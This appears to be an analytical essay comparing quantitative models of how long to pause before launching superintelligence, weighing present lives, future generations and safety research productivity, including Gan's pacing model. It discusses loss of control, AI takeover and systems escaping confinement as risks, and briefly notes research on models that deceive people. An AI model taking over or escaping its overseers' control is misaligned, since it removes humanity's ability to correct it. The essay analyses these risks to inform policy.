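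The evidence on misuse also concerns disasters much smaller than the ones in Binder's model. Humanity would recover from an epidemic that killed 100,000 people. A pessimistic assumption is that AI multiplies the risk of an existential pandemic by five, as the specialists thought it might for smaller outbreaks. If engineered pandemics account for half of a state risk of 0.1 percent, the total would then rise to 0.3 percent, and the best wait would fall from 30 years to 19.

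State risk could also keep climbing as skills and equipment spread. If it starts at 0.1 percent a year and grows by 10 percent annually, the best length for a pause is about 15 years. If people instead use the time and the permitted AI tools to reduce it by 5 percent annually, the risk from all future years adds up to only about 2 percent, so even a very long pause would add little risk. Existing AI probably raises state risk, but only an enormous increase would rule out a pause of a few years while safety research was making good progress.

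### What superintelligence would remove

Binder assumes that an aligned superintelligence would end all other existential risk. If it would end only some of that risk, the model overstates how much risk waiting adds. Suppose the yearly risk is λ before the launch and μ afterwards. Humanity faces a yearly risk of at least μ either way, so a year of delay adds only λ − μ, which should replace λ in the formula for the threshold. If superintelligence would halve a state risk of 0.1 percent a year, the best wait grows from 30 years to 37.

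Some danger would probably remain even after superintelligence was built. A capable system could presumably provide better vaccines and earlier detection, which could make pandemics much less dangerous. But the risk of nuclear war depends more on what governments want, and a superintelligence that faithfully served one government might make that government more willing to threaten others. Carlsmith expects superintelligence to make civilisation much more secure eventually, but he wouldn't be surprised if the first years after its creation were still dangerous, and he notes that it could create new threats of its own.

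If state risk is constant, the time a safe superintelligence takes to reduce the other dangers doesn't affect the best launch date. If it needs ten years, humanity must live through those ten years whether the launch is in 2030 or 2050, and delaying the launch by a year still delays the protection by a year. But any extra danger during those ten years, such as a war over who controls the new system, should count as part of the transition risk.

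Such a war could even start before the launch. *AI takeoff and nuclear war* describes how a country that is falling behind might attack while it still can, because it expects its rival to gain the power to take over the world without fear of retaliation. According to an article in Lawfare, advanced AI could also let one nuclear power disable another's arsenal, destroying the deterrence that has kept the peace between them. Racing to superintelligence would bring these dangers sooner, so the risk of nuclear war is a poor argument for speed if the race is one of its causes. A pause agreed early could give the rivals time to reassure each other, but one that began when a rival was a few months from victory might prolong the most dangerous moment.

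### When speed is safer

Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue more generally for speed. They too distinguish state risk, which builds up over time, from transition risk, which builds up with progress, but in their model technology advances continuously instead of through a single launch.

They first consider a world with only state risk. Let *A* be the level of technology, h(A) the yearly risk at that level, and v(A) the speed at which the world moves through it. The total risk over all time is

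X = ∫ h(A) / v(A) dA,

and the chance of surviving for ever is e^(−X). Moving twice as fast through a dangerous stretch halves the time spent there, and so halves the risk it adds. If technology eventually makes the world safe, faster progress brings that safety sooner. If it never does, catastrophe is certain at any speed. Stopping for ever at today's level would also be fatal in the end, since today's yearly risk would never go away.

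Rising wealth strengthens the argument, because richer people gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose by dying, so they should be willing to spend more on safety. Risk could then rise at first and fall later, as pollution has in some countries. But the gain from a modest acceleration may be small. In one worked example, jumping ten years ahead in technology raises a 65 percent chance of long-term survival by only about 0.7 percentage points.

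Some risk accrues with technological progress rather than with time. If each new technology carries a fixed risk, developing them faster doesn't change the total risk. If hurrying makes each one more dangerous, it does add to the total. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call the overall effect of speed on this kind of risk ambiguous.

Their model favours speed when most of the danger comes from lingering and preparation does little to make the next step safer. If safety research works, AI fits the second condition badly, because launching later is safer. In Binder's terms, AI meets that condition only when δ is close to zero, and when δ is zero the threshold for launching rises to 100 percent. Anyone who thinks safety research during a pause would achieve nothing should therefore want either to launch now or never to launch.

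The argument is also about the pace of technology as a whole. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that speeding up vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may well do more good than changing the overall speed of research, and they deny that their results count against regulating dangerous technologies. Restraining superintelligence while other work continues is closer to this kind of selective policy. But it would still slow fields that more powerful AI would have helped, and the broader the ban, the more their argument applies.

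The revised version of *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) concludes that the safest rate of technological growth is typically above zero and may easily be high. This counts against permanent stagnation, but the safest rate could still be lower than the present one, and a temporary pause in one technology isn't stagnation. *Strategy* (2026), from the business newsletter 2PM, is therefore wrong to infer from the paper that slowing down usually makes catastrophe more likely.

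The benefits of wealth depend on governments responding sensibly to risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner admit that a severe and lasting policy failure could reverse their result. They cite Shulman and Thornley, who argue that the actual response to existential risk is far from optimal. Competition that penalises careful AI developers looks like such a failure.

Another objection, in *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, is that rushing ahead may be a mistake if risk is low now but will later peak at a very high level. In the model, people who want humanity to survive for ever must cross that peak eventually, and crossing it slowly is worse. But someone who mainly cares about the next few centuries could reasonably prefer to stay where the risk is low. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that acceleration can shorten civilisation's life expectancy in some cases.

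### Actors who fear for themselves

Binder's threshold is right for humanity as a whole, but a government or company deciding when to launch may care more about its own survival. A government that fears a nuclear attack faces a higher yearly risk of destruction than humanity does, and superintelligence might protect it. If it puts its own risk at 1 percent a year, it should be willing to launch once the transition risk falls to 9 percent, although humanity should wait until that risk falls to 1 percent. If the transition risk starts at 20 percent, the government would launch after 8 years instead of 30, lowering humanity's chance of a good future from about 96 percent to about 90 percent.

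Binder concludes that publishing safety research can make catastrophe more likely. Suppose transition risk is 12 percent and someone publishes a technique that cuts it to 8. The government will then launch immediately, although humanity would still gain by waiting. Without the technique, the government would have waited about three years, until the risk fell to 9 percent. If it would certainly have launched then, the technique still helped, because it lowered the risk at launch from 9 percent to 8. But if rival governments would have used those three years to agree on a longer wait, publishing the technique made catastrophe more likely.

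## What waiting costs the people alive now

Binder, in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, judges a launch date only by humanity's chance of reaching a good future, so the only downside of a 30-year wait is the added risk of another catastrophe. But about 170,000 people die every day, mostly from disease and old age. If a safe superintelligence could cure disease and reverse ageing, each year of delay would deprive tens of millions of people of a much longer life. Bostrom calculates the best wait for only the people alive today, and his answers are usually much shorter.

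### Surgery or Russian roulette

Some writers compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette, where a healthy player risks death for no good reason. Bostrom compares it to a bypass operation for a patient with severe heart disease. Without the operation, the patient can expect to live several more months, with a small daily risk of death that adds up. The operation might kill the patient at once, but success would bring many years of better health. The patient could wait for a more skilful surgeon, but might die while waiting.

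The comparison to a terminal patient fits individuals better than it fits humanity. Everyone alive today will die without some medical breakthrough, but new people are born, and humanity could continue for a very long time without superintelligence. The comparison applies to the species only if future people don't count. Bostrom makes that assumption openly. He takes the person-affecting view in this paper and leaves the impersonal view for later work. He also sets aside what he calls "arcane" matters, such as whether we live in a simulation.

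### Launching now or never

In the simplest version of the model, humanity either launches superintelligence today or never does. Without superintelligence, the average person has about 40 years left, roughly the global life expectancy at birth (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). With it, medicine keeps everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country. Those 20-year-olds have about a 0.07 percent chance of dying each year, and at that constant rate people would live another 1,400 years on average.

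If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone immediately, launching raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any *x* below about 97 percent. At that level of risk, a 3 percent chance of 1,400 years is worth about as much as a certain 40.

The highest acceptable risk falls quickly if the benefits are smaller. It would be 33 percent if superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, or 67 percent if life also became twice as good. So the 97 percent figure depends on a cure for ageing, and on people valuing a year of life centuries from now as much as next year.

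### Choosing a date

Someone considering a pause has a third option, which is to launch later, when the risk is lower. Bostrom's timing model finds the launch date that gives people the longest expected life. It uses four quantities:

- *p₀* is the chance that a launch today would kill everyone.
- *r* is the rate of safety progress, which Binder called δ. (In Binder's formula, *r* stood for the transition risk itself.) If research removes 10 percent of the remaining risk each year, *r* is −ln(0.9), or about 0.105.
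- *m₀* is a person's yearly chance of dying before the launch, which he sets at 1/40, or 2.5 percent.
- *m₁* is the yearly chance of dying after a successful launch, 1/1,400 or about 0.07 percent.

The best wait in years is then

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)].

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the model recommends launching immediately.

The formula balances what people gain and lose by waiting slightly longer. If the current risk is *p*, a year of research lowers it by about r × p. During that year, people also have a chance m₀ of dying, which costs them the long life they would have had if the launch had succeeded, so the loss is m₀ × (1 − p). They do get one more year of ordinary life, which is worth little next to 1,400 years and appears in the formula as m₁. Waiting stops being worthwhile when the risk reaches

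p = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r).

This is almost the same as Binder's threshold, λ / (λ + δ), with the death rate of individuals in place of the state risk. The two models give such different dates because 2.5 percent is 25 times the 0.1 percent state risk in Binder's 30-year example.

If the starting risk is 20 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, it reaches the 18.6 percent threshold in about eight months. At the start, waiting lowers the risk by about 2.1 percentage points a year, but ordinary deaths during the wait offset about 2 points of that gain. In the model, launching at once gives an expected 1,120 years of life. Waiting for the ideal date adds only about one year, and waiting until next year gives nearly the same result as launching now.

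It distinguishes more clearly when the starting risk is higher. The table gives Bostrom's best waits for a range of cases.

| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

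Long waits make sense when the risk starts high and research reduces it at a moderate speed. If research is fast, a launch is soon safe enough, and if it is slow, waiting saves too few lives to justify the deaths in the meantime. Anyone who puts the risk of a launch today at 50% and thinks research removes a tenth of the risk each year should want to wait nine years, even for purely selfish reasons, though people often read the paper as an argument for haste.

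Bostrom also builds a staged model, in which safety research goes fastest once a nearly finished system exists.

### How many people die each year

The eight-month answer depends heavily on its assumed death rate of 2.5 percent a year. Carlsmith thinks that rate is much too high, though he hasn't fully traced the reason for the difference. He uses 0.75 percent, because about 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year. His rate lowers the launch threshold from 18.6 percent to 6 percent and lengthens the best wait from eight months to about eleven years.

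The two rates differ because Bostrom converts an average of 40 remaining years into a yearly chance of dying that is the same at every age. Deaths are actually concentrated in old age, and most people alive today are far from old, so his rate matches the average remaining lifetime but overstates how many people die early. At his rate, 22 percent of people alive today, or nearly 1.8 billion, would die within ten years, compared with about 7 percent, or 600 million, at the current death rate.

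For a delay of a few years, the current death rate of 0.75 percent a year is clearly the better guide. Over several decades it becomes too low, because the people alive today will age and no newborns join the group to keep its average age down. A constant 0.75 percent would imply that the average person has 133 years left. For a choice between launching now and never launching, or for a delay of 40 years or more, 2.5 percent is more accurate.

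A better model would let the death rate rise as today's population aged. The best launch date would then depend on the death rate at launch. If that rate had risen to 1 percent, people in the example should wait about eight and a half years. So the realistic wait in this case is probably a little under eleven years, and the eight-month figure comes mostly from assuming that everyone has the same chance of dying each year.

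A single rate also obscures a conflict between people with different chances of dying. By the same formula, a frail person with a 6 percent chance of dying each year should accept any launch risk below 36 percent, while someone with a 0.5 percent chance should wait until the risk is below 4 percent. If the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year, the first person would want to launch today and the second would want to wait about 16 years.

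### What people value

People care about more than life expectancy, and Bostrom adds other considerations one at a time. Each row of this table keeps the assumptions in the rows above it, and the risk falls by 10 percent a year in every row.

| Assumption added | Best wait from 20% risk | Best wait from 50% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Only length of life counts | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| Later years count for less (3% a year) | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
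| Life after launch is twice as good | Launch now | 6.7 years |
| People dislike gambling with their lives | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

Discounting makes people more patient here because most of the benefit lies far in the future. At 3 percent a year, a year of life a century from now is worth a twentieth of a year today. At that rate, a person would value life after launch at less than twice an ordinary life, though it is 35 times as long. In the choice between launching now and never launching, discounting lowers the highest acceptable risk from 97 to 44 percent.

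A better life after launch favors launching sooner, since each year of delay is spent living the worse one. But with the same discounting and rate of safety progress, even an infinitely good life wouldn't justify launching immediately if the risk were above about 34 percent, because waiting a little would improve the odds of getting that life.

Few people would toss a coin to either double their remaining years or die on the spot. To account for this risk aversion, Bostrom uses estimates from health economics and assumes that each extra year matters less the more years a person already has. Before any discounting, a life 35 times as long then counts as about 14 times as valuable. This lengthens the waits slightly.

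He also considers priority for the worse off, the view that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who has less. The old, sick and poor have less to lose from a failed launch and more to gain from a successful one, and many of them won't live until the odds improve. People in poor countries are younger on average, but they still have fewer years left than people in rich countries. Giving extra weight to the interests of these groups therefore favours an earlier launch.

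One objection to this conclusion is that people who reach about 70 have had a full life and gain little from more years. The young would then have the stronger claim, and the best wait would be much longer. Bostrom replies that extra years seem unappealing in old age mainly because of illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. Even now, old people value their remaining time. In a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

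Another weakness is that he ranks who is worse off by how people would fare without superintelligence, which puts the old and the sick at the bottom. If the launch fails, the worst off are children, who die after only a few years of life. Someone who gives priority to whoever ends up worst off could reasonably want a longer wait.

### Whether this is the right thing to maximise

The most common complaint is that the paper ignores future generations. Haggstrom acknowledges that the paper says this openly but calls the disclaimer a "deniability clause". He argues that a philosopher who first publishes the case for hurrying and postpones the other half is responsible for that choice, since a misaligned superintelligence might arrive before the second paper is published.

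Bostrom has answered similar complaints from readers. He thinks the person-affecting view may be one part of a more plausible view, though he doesn't claim that it is correct or that he would endorse it all things considered. He wants to examine the parts separately, as he did with the impersonal view in earlier papers. He considers the impersonal view even further from how governments behave, since they spend far more on their present citizens than on people who might live millennia from now.

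One reader tested the view by imagining an earlier generation offered a gamble with a 5 percent chance of very long life and a 95 percent chance of extinction. Under the simple model, that generation should have accepted, and we would almost certainly never have been born. The same reader doubted that politicians hold the pure person-affecting view, since almost all of them would call universal infertility a catastrophe even if everyone now alive had a happy life. Most people probably care about future generations, but less than about themselves and their families.

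Even moderate concern for future generations makes the wait much longer. Another reader reran the timing model for people willing to give up 10 percent of their own life expectancy for those generations. With a starting risk of 20 percent and the death rate Bostrom used, they would wait eleven years instead of eight months, and could still expect to live about 1,000 years. If they would give up half their life expectancy, they would wait at least 28 years in every case the reader tested.

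Even if only present people count, one can also object to the use of averages. Bostrom notes that the chance of extinction in his model could equally stand for the expected share of the population that dies. The simple model therefore gives the same score to a 97 percent chance that everyone dies and to a plan that certainly kills 97 percent of people so that the other 3 percent can live for 1,400 years. Almost everyone would find the second option monstrous. But anyone who cares even slightly about future generations has a reason to think the first is worse, because the second leaves survivors who can have children.

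Bostrom replies that the simple model shows only that a launch would raise life expectancy, not that a 97 percent risk is acceptable. The model leaves out how fairly the years are shared, and his later models include some of what it omits. He adds that killing people by lottery may differ morally from allowing technology to advance, even when the expected numbers match, and that many people object to unequal outcomes as well as unequal chances.

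These replies successfully defend him against the claim that he would accept the monstrous plan. They are a weaker defense of the timing model, which also uses averages. If the starting risk is 50 percent and falls by 5 percent a year, the model's optimal launch date comes when there is still a 32 percent chance of killing everyone. A company that launches such a system is also hard to describe as merely allowing technology to advance, since particular people decide to launch it on everyone's behalf.

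Carlsmith points out that people don't behave as if they wanted what the model maximises. If they did, they would be obsessed with surviving until superintelligence arrived, and he sees no sign that they are making a mistake by their own standards. Cryonics, freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them later, is a good test. Bostrom thinks there is a reasonable chance that present methods already preserve people well enough, yet almost nobody signs up, which he attributes partly to social obstacles. Carlsmith thinks the chance of revival is well below 50 percent, but under the simple model even a 5 percent chance of another 1,400 years would be worth more than the 40 years an average person has left.

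The paper's defence is that people can misunderstand their own interests, and may disagree about how risky AI is or how good life would be afterwards. Haggstrom considers this kind of defence paternalistic. He thinks most ordinary people would find it absurd to be asked what risk of dying in an AI disaster they would accept in return for living to 1,000. He wants a solid majority of the world's population to give informed consent before anyone takes the gamble.

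The surgery comparison supports him on this point, because a surgeon needs the patient's agreement. When the researcher Jan Kulveit raised this, Bostrom replied that a patient deciding about an operation still benefits from an analysis of the odds, whoever has the final say. That is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but nobody could opt out of a failed launch the way a patient can refuse surgery. Even if the odds favoured most people, imposing a launch on a minority who refused would need a separate argument.

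### If future people count

On the impersonal view, the same delay seems to do almost no harm. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom argued that even a very long delay in technological progress can be worthwhile if it lowers existential risk. Suppose a flourishing civilisation could last a billion years. A one-year delay would then lose about a billionth of the future, while cutting existential risk by one percentage point would save a hundredth of it, enough to justify a delay of up to ten million years.

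He later estimated that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives, according to a passage Haggstrom quotes. That is more people than die in a year. Someone who accepts the estimate can fully recognise the harm that a delay does to people alive today and still consider it a small part of the total.

Binder's model recommends waiting decades rather than ten million years, because the state risk continues during the delay and threatens the same enormous future. The impersonal view makes the delay in benefits almost irrelevant, but it gives more weight to every other existential danger. Binder was surprised by how easily it could turn out to be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few percent.

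If the starting risk is 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year, then with the more realistic death rate the best wait is about a decade on the person-affecting view and about three decades on the impersonal view. A person unsure which view is right can therefore support the first several years of a well-run pause on either one. The views disagree about whether to continue after that, and about whether to wait at all when the starting risk is low. At 5 percent, launching immediately is best on the person-affecting view, even with Carlsmith's death rate, while the best wait in Binder's model is still about 16 years if the state risk is 0.1 percent.

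### Whether the future has to be human

Matthew Barnett (not the Barnett who wrote *The Closing Window*) argues that the usual impersonal case for delay rests on a preference for the human species, and that its supporters rarely admit this. An asteroid that killed everyone would leave an empty planet, but AI systems that killed or replaced humanity might build a civilisation of their own, with beings whose lives were worth living. A utilitarian who cares about all conscious beings equally has no obvious reason to prefer a human future to that one.

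He agrees that extinction would be terrible for the people alive at the time. But those people also stand to gain from better medicine, so if the billions of future years are left out, the comparison is again roughly the person-affecting one. He thinks speeding up looks sensible for someone who puts the risk of extinction below about 15 percent, and delay looks sensible for someone who puts it above 50 percent.

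Supporters of delay reply that AI systems might not be conscious, in which case a universe full of them would contain nothing of value, or that they might be conscious but care about nothing worth caring about. Barnett answers that an AI civilisation could just as well turn out better than ours, and that without evidence either way we shouldn't assume it would be worse. But we do have some evidence that human lives can go well, and none about the systems that might replace us. A system that took over because its makers failed to give it the aims they intended seems unlikely to produce good lives, though this is a guess about minds nobody has built.

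The strength of the challenge depends on how close the two futures are in value. If an AI civilisation would on average be worth 90 percent as much as a human one, a takeover would still destroy a tenth of the value of an enormous future, and preventing it would justify a very long delay. The impersonal case for delay fails only if the AI future is worth about as much as the human one, or more. That is much harder to believe than the claim that AI systems might have some moral value.

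People can also oppose replacement without being utilitarians. They may think humanity has a right to decide its own future, or want their children and culture to survive. Barnett is correct that these are additional moral premises, and anyone who relies on them should say so. But they are widely held, and a policy that affects everyone can reasonably take them into account.

### What a pause would leave in use

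All these models assume that life before the launch stays much as it is now. A pause on more capable systems would leave existing AI in use, and much of its benefit has yet to reach people. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening…* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports a Swedish randomised trial of about 106,000 women. Radiologists using AI found 80.5 percent of breast cancers at screening, compared with 73.8 percent for pairs of radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. Cancers found between screenings were 12 percent less common in the AI group, though chance could explain that difference.

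The trial does not show how many lives such tools will save, and better screening is far from a cure for ageing. A pause forgoes only the extra benefit that more capable systems could provide over permitted ones. That benefit is probably small for reading scans and could be very large for ageing.

Aguirre expects restraint to make little difference overall to the benefits people get from AI. In Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future*, he argues that tool AI could provide almost everything people want from the technology. The world already has millions of scientists, and he would give them powerful tools instead of building artificial colleagues to replace them. A tool could be very capable but narrow, or general but unable to act independently. People could also combine several such tools into a larger system and still follow what each part was doing.

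He admits that cures for all diseases would take longer this way and calls this "a real cost". He answers that haste could destroy everything, while after a wait almost everyone would still get the benefits. That is true if "everyone" means humanity over the long run, or if the wait is short, but not for the people who die first. At the current death rate, more than a billion people would die during a 20-year wait. Bostrom's paper is strongest here because it quantifies a loss that supporters of a pause tend to mention only briefly.

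Tool AI could reduce that loss by keeping people alive during the wait. Bostrom imagines age-related decline falling by 90 percent within five years without superintelligence. People might then prefer to wait 50 years before launching superintelligence, since they would lose no more than they now would by waiting ten. Even if permitted tools only halved the current death rate, to 0.375 percent a year, the best wait in the 20 percent example would grow from about 11 years to about 19.

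He doubts that such gains would come quickly, because new treatments need long clinical trials and then have to reach billions of people. Carlsmith expects people to miss the forbidden systems more than Aguirre hopes, and treats tool AI as a temporary stage on the way to safe superintelligence. He thinks giving up the main benefits of superintelligence forever could be a catastrophe in its own right.

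## How much safety the extra time buys

A pause is worth having only if the danger falls while it lasts, so every estimate of how long to wait depends on safety productivity, or how quickly safety work reduces the danger. Nobody has measured this in units of risk. Researchers can show that a technique makes today's models deceive people less often, but they can't say by how many percentage points it lowers the chance of losing control of a superintelligence, because none exists to test it on.

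Dario Amodei argued in September 2026 that current models make safety research far more productive than it was a few years ago. Gan, an economist who has modelled how a government might pace AI companies, replies that this is a reason for optimism but doesn't provide a figure that a regulator could use.

People who model pauses therefore have to guess, and their guesses differ widely. For a 30-year wait, Binder assumes that research removes 10 percent of the remaining risk each year. In Gan's main scenario, it removes 8.3 percent a month. A one-year pause would remove a tenth of the risk at Binder's rate and nearly two thirds at Gan's.

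### The guesses behind Gan's figures

Gan took the main inputs from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which the forecasting group published in August 2026. A week earlier, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies had asked the US government to support work on ways to pace AI development. The project spent most of that week working out what the government could do on its own, and proposed four options:

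- A temporary pause, in which companies may not improve their most capable models. The government could enforce it by making them spend all their computing power on serving customers.
- Minimum shares of computing power, for example 70 percent for customers and 25 percent for published safety research. That would leave 5 percent for making models more capable.
- A lag, under which companies may use AI to help with AI research only if the model finished training at least nine months ago.
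- A cap on risk, under which outside assessors estimate the danger each company creates. The example is a 1 percent chance of existential catastrophe per company per month.

Companies would have to publish their safety research because a regulator can't easily tell it apart from work that makes models more capable. A company that passed off capabilities work as safety research would be paying for discoveries and giving them to its competitors. But companies would keep their best code out of experiments they had to publish, which could make the safety research less useful.

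The project prefers the risk cap, if a government can run it competently, because the cap would slow companies most when the danger was greatest. To show how strict a cap might be, the project imagined that at full speed it would take 18 months to get from the first AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top human experts at nearly everything. It put the chance of permanently losing control during those months at 75 percent, and guessed that the cap would cut this to about 40 percent while keeping the United States ahead of China. The project said it was highly uncertain about these illustrative numbers.

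Gan treats the fall from 75 to 40 percent as the effect of a 12-month pause during which computing power doesn't grow, and works backwards to the safety productivity needed to produce it, which is the 8.3 percent a month. Gan's results follow from the project's guesses and don't test whether those guesses are right.

### How the danger adds up

In Gan's model, a company going at full speed devotes half of its computing power to making models more capable, 5 percent to safety research and 45 percent to serving customers. Its total computing power doubles every six months.

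Danger comes from running the current model and from moving to a stronger one. The danger of running a model builds up each month and is greater for more capable models. The danger of moving to a stronger model depends on how far the company advances, however long it takes. Safety knowledge reduces both:

monthly danger = (danger of running the current model + danger per step × speed of progress) × e^(−S).

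*S* is the stock of safety knowledge, and adding 0.69 to it halves the danger. In the basic version, knowledge gained from a weak model protects every stronger one equally well. If the monthly dangers add up to *H*, the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), so a 75 percent chance means *H* is about 1.39.

AI systems speed up the research that produces their successors, so a company at full speed takes 15 months to cover the first half of the capability range and only three months to cover the second. Three quarters of the total danger falls in those last three months.

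### Two promises that can conflict

A government that wants to pace AI might promise its citizens that the monthly danger will stay below a limit and that development won't fall more than a year behind. The project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped. Gan shows that the government can't keep both promises if safety research is too unproductive.

The limit on danger in Gan's scenario is about 1.6 percent a month for each of three companies. Without any safety knowledge, merely running the final model would exceed this limit 57 times over, so researchers must halve the danger almost six times. If companies devote all their computing power to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, and the whole job takes 17.2 months. (Returns diminish steeply. Twenty times the usual computing power makes safety research only 2.7 times as fast.)

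Development would take 18 months at full speed, and the limit on delay allows another 12, so researchers have 30 months. If safety productivity is *a* times Gan's main estimate, they need 17.2 / *a* months, and they can finish in time only if

17.2 / *a* ≤ 30, or *a* ≥ 0.57.

If companies were half as productive as estimated, they would need 34 months. The same work would take 14 years at Binder's rate of progress, which is about a tenth of Gan's. A different schedule can't make up the shortfall, because companies lack the necessary knowledge and the calculation already assumes they produce it as fast as they can, so the government must accept either more danger or more delay.

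The limit on danger can raise the chance of catastrophe when safety research is weak, because companies spend a long time just below the limit and the risk adds up. In one version of the model, safety research is a quarter as productive as in the main scenario, while the chance of catastrophe at full speed is still 75 percent. The limit delays development by 52 months and raises the chance of catastrophe to 95 percent.

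Gan compared the project's options across ten versions of the model, with each option set to cause a year's delay. Minimum shares lowered the chance of catastrophe in every version, by between 15 and 71 percentage points. The risk cap lowered it by as much as 74 points in some versions but raised it by as much as 24 in others. This is some evidence for preferring minimum shares, the cruder rule, when nobody knows how productive safety research is. But companies in Gan's model can respond to the cap only by slowing down and doing more safety research. The AI Futures Project hopes real companies would also switch to safer designs, which the model doesn't include.

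### Learning first

Gan's best-known way to keep both promises is to do the safety research first. For 12 months, the company puts all its computing power into safety and doesn't improve its models. It then follows its original development schedule a year late. By then its computing power has quadrupled, so development that would have used half of it uses only an eighth, and the rest can go to more safety research.

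This policy fulfills both promises if safety productivity is at least 0.69 times Gan's main estimate. At 0.69, the chance of catastrophe is 8 percent, compared with 75 percent at full speed in the main scenario. Between 0.57 and 0.69, nobody knows whether any policy would work.

Customers lose 13 percent of the value of the services they would have received over five years. They get nothing for the first 30 months, and the total loss is almost twice the value of what they would have received in the first two years at full speed. If the regulator could rule out safety productivity below the main estimate, a version that starts with seven and a half months of safety research would be enough. Customers would then lose 4.1 percent of the value of five years of services, and the risk would again be 8 percent. Better evidence about safety productivity would therefore be worth a great deal to customers.

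Two assumptions may make the policy look better than it is. The first is that computing power keeps doubling every six months even though the company sells nothing for two and a half years, so somebody else would have to pay for the new chips. The second is that knowledge from weak models carries over to strong ones. If half of that knowledge is lost, the policy can't achieve both promised results even at the main estimate of productivity.

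### Pausing early or late

In Gan's model, it is generally better to pause early. Safety knowledge gained early reduces the risk from every later AI model, and pausing carries little risk while the current model is weak. The table shows what happens when a company developing AI at full speed stops for 12 months, moves its development computing power to safety research, and then resumes its old schedule. Without the pause, the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent in every row.

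| Safety research on the strongest models | Knowledge that carries over | Best month to pause | Catastrophe if the pause comes at once | Catastrophe if it comes in the best month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No more productive | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Three times as productive | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| No more productive | Half | 2 | 31% | 31% |
| Three times as productive | Half | 9 | 30% | 27% |

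Waiting to pause helps noticeably only when strong models make research much more productive and early knowledge also fades. Even then, waiting gains only 3 percentage points, while pausing at all gains 45 or more.

An early pause helps a little even if safety research achieves nothing. Spending twelve months with the first, fairly harmless model adds 0.028 to the total danger *H*. But computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the company later passes through the more dangerous levels faster, which reduces *H* by 0.201. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to about 70 percent. A pause that begins after about month 13 raises the chance instead, because the company spends the pause with a dangerous model. A pause that begins in month 15 raises it by nearly 8 percentage points.

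Bostrom gives nearly the opposite advice, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He would move quickly until a superintelligent system was ready to deploy, and then pause before releasing it widely. Until such a system exists, researchers have to study weaker ones and hope that their methods will carry over. Once it exists, they can test it under controlled conditions, add oversight to it and use its abilities to speed up their own work. He expects rapid progress at first, slowing as they solve the easier problems. The table shows one version of his staged model.

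| Stage of the pause | Length | Yearly fall in risk | Risk at the end, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| First access to the finished system | 3.6 months | 70% | 14% |
| Further study with help from advanced AI | 1 year | 25% | 10% |
| Slower progress on harder problems | 5 years | 5% | 8% |
| Fundamental research | No limit | 2% | Falls slowly |

With these rates, Bostrom finds that the best pause is 3.6 months if the risk starts at 5 percent and about 1.3 years if it starts at 20 percent. He also considers a case where people can choose how fast to build the system. Suppose it would normally be finished in five years, a launch today would carry a 20 percent risk, and safety research before it is finished would remove only 5 percent of the risk each year. The best plan is then to build the system as soon as possible, study it for 1.3 years and launch it 3.7 years ahead of schedule.

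The AI Futures Project also wants most of the slowdown to come late, when AI systems are capable enough to help with safety research and government. Gan reaches a different conclusion from the project's own numbers because the main scenario assumes that late safety research is no more productive than early research and that early knowledge doesn't fade. Together, the opposite assumptions would favour waiting.

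The models disagree more about how dangerous it is to keep a superintelligent system in the laboratory. In Bostrom's model, AI can cause a catastrophe only when people launch it, so researchers can study the finished system without risking a takeover. In Gan's, a system can escape control as soon as it is running, and by the end of the full-speed schedule, pausing for one month carries a risk of more than 40 percent. Researchers should therefore wait to pause until they have the system, as in Bostrom's model, only if they can reliably confine it. Otherwise, they need to have done most of the safety work before they build it.

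The two proposals are more similar than they look, because Gan counts time from when AI can fully automate software engineering. Gan's argument for pausing early is therefore an argument for pausing at that point, with a system that researchers could already learn a lot from. Members of the AI Futures Project give median dates between 2027 and 2030 for full automation of software engineering. They are confident that slowing down sharply at about that point would be good, but they disagree about starting today. Some think it would be clearly good, and others think it would be neutral or slightly good.

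Bostrom's pauses are short partly because of whose interests he counts. In the example that starts at 20 percent, suppose we use the current death rate of 0.75 percent a year and count only length of life. The best pause is still 1.3 years if progress later slows to 5 percent a year, but 6.3 years if it slows only to 10 percent. On the impersonal view, with a state risk of 0.1 percent a year, the same staged rates give a best pause of about 33 years. Fast early progress is a good reason to pause late, but it doesn't by itself make a short pause best.

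### Overhang

An overhang grows during a pause if manufacturers keep making chips and researchers keep finding more efficient algorithms. Companies could also generate training data and save it for when the pause ends. The AI Futures Project compares computing power that sits unused under an international agreement to "dry tinder".

In Gan's model, an overhang could speed up development after a pause. If a company pauses for 12 months at the start, its computing power quadruples in the meantime. If it then puts half of that computing power into development, as usual, it finishes 18 months' work in about 11. The 12-month pause therefore delays the final system by about five months.

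In the model, this faster restart is a benefit and accounts for the entire 0.201 saving. This result follows from the assumption that each advance is equally dangerous at any speed. People who worry about racing usually believe that hurried advances are more dangerous because developers have less time to notice problems. Gan acknowledges that catching up after a pause could add risk if danger rises more than in proportion to speed.

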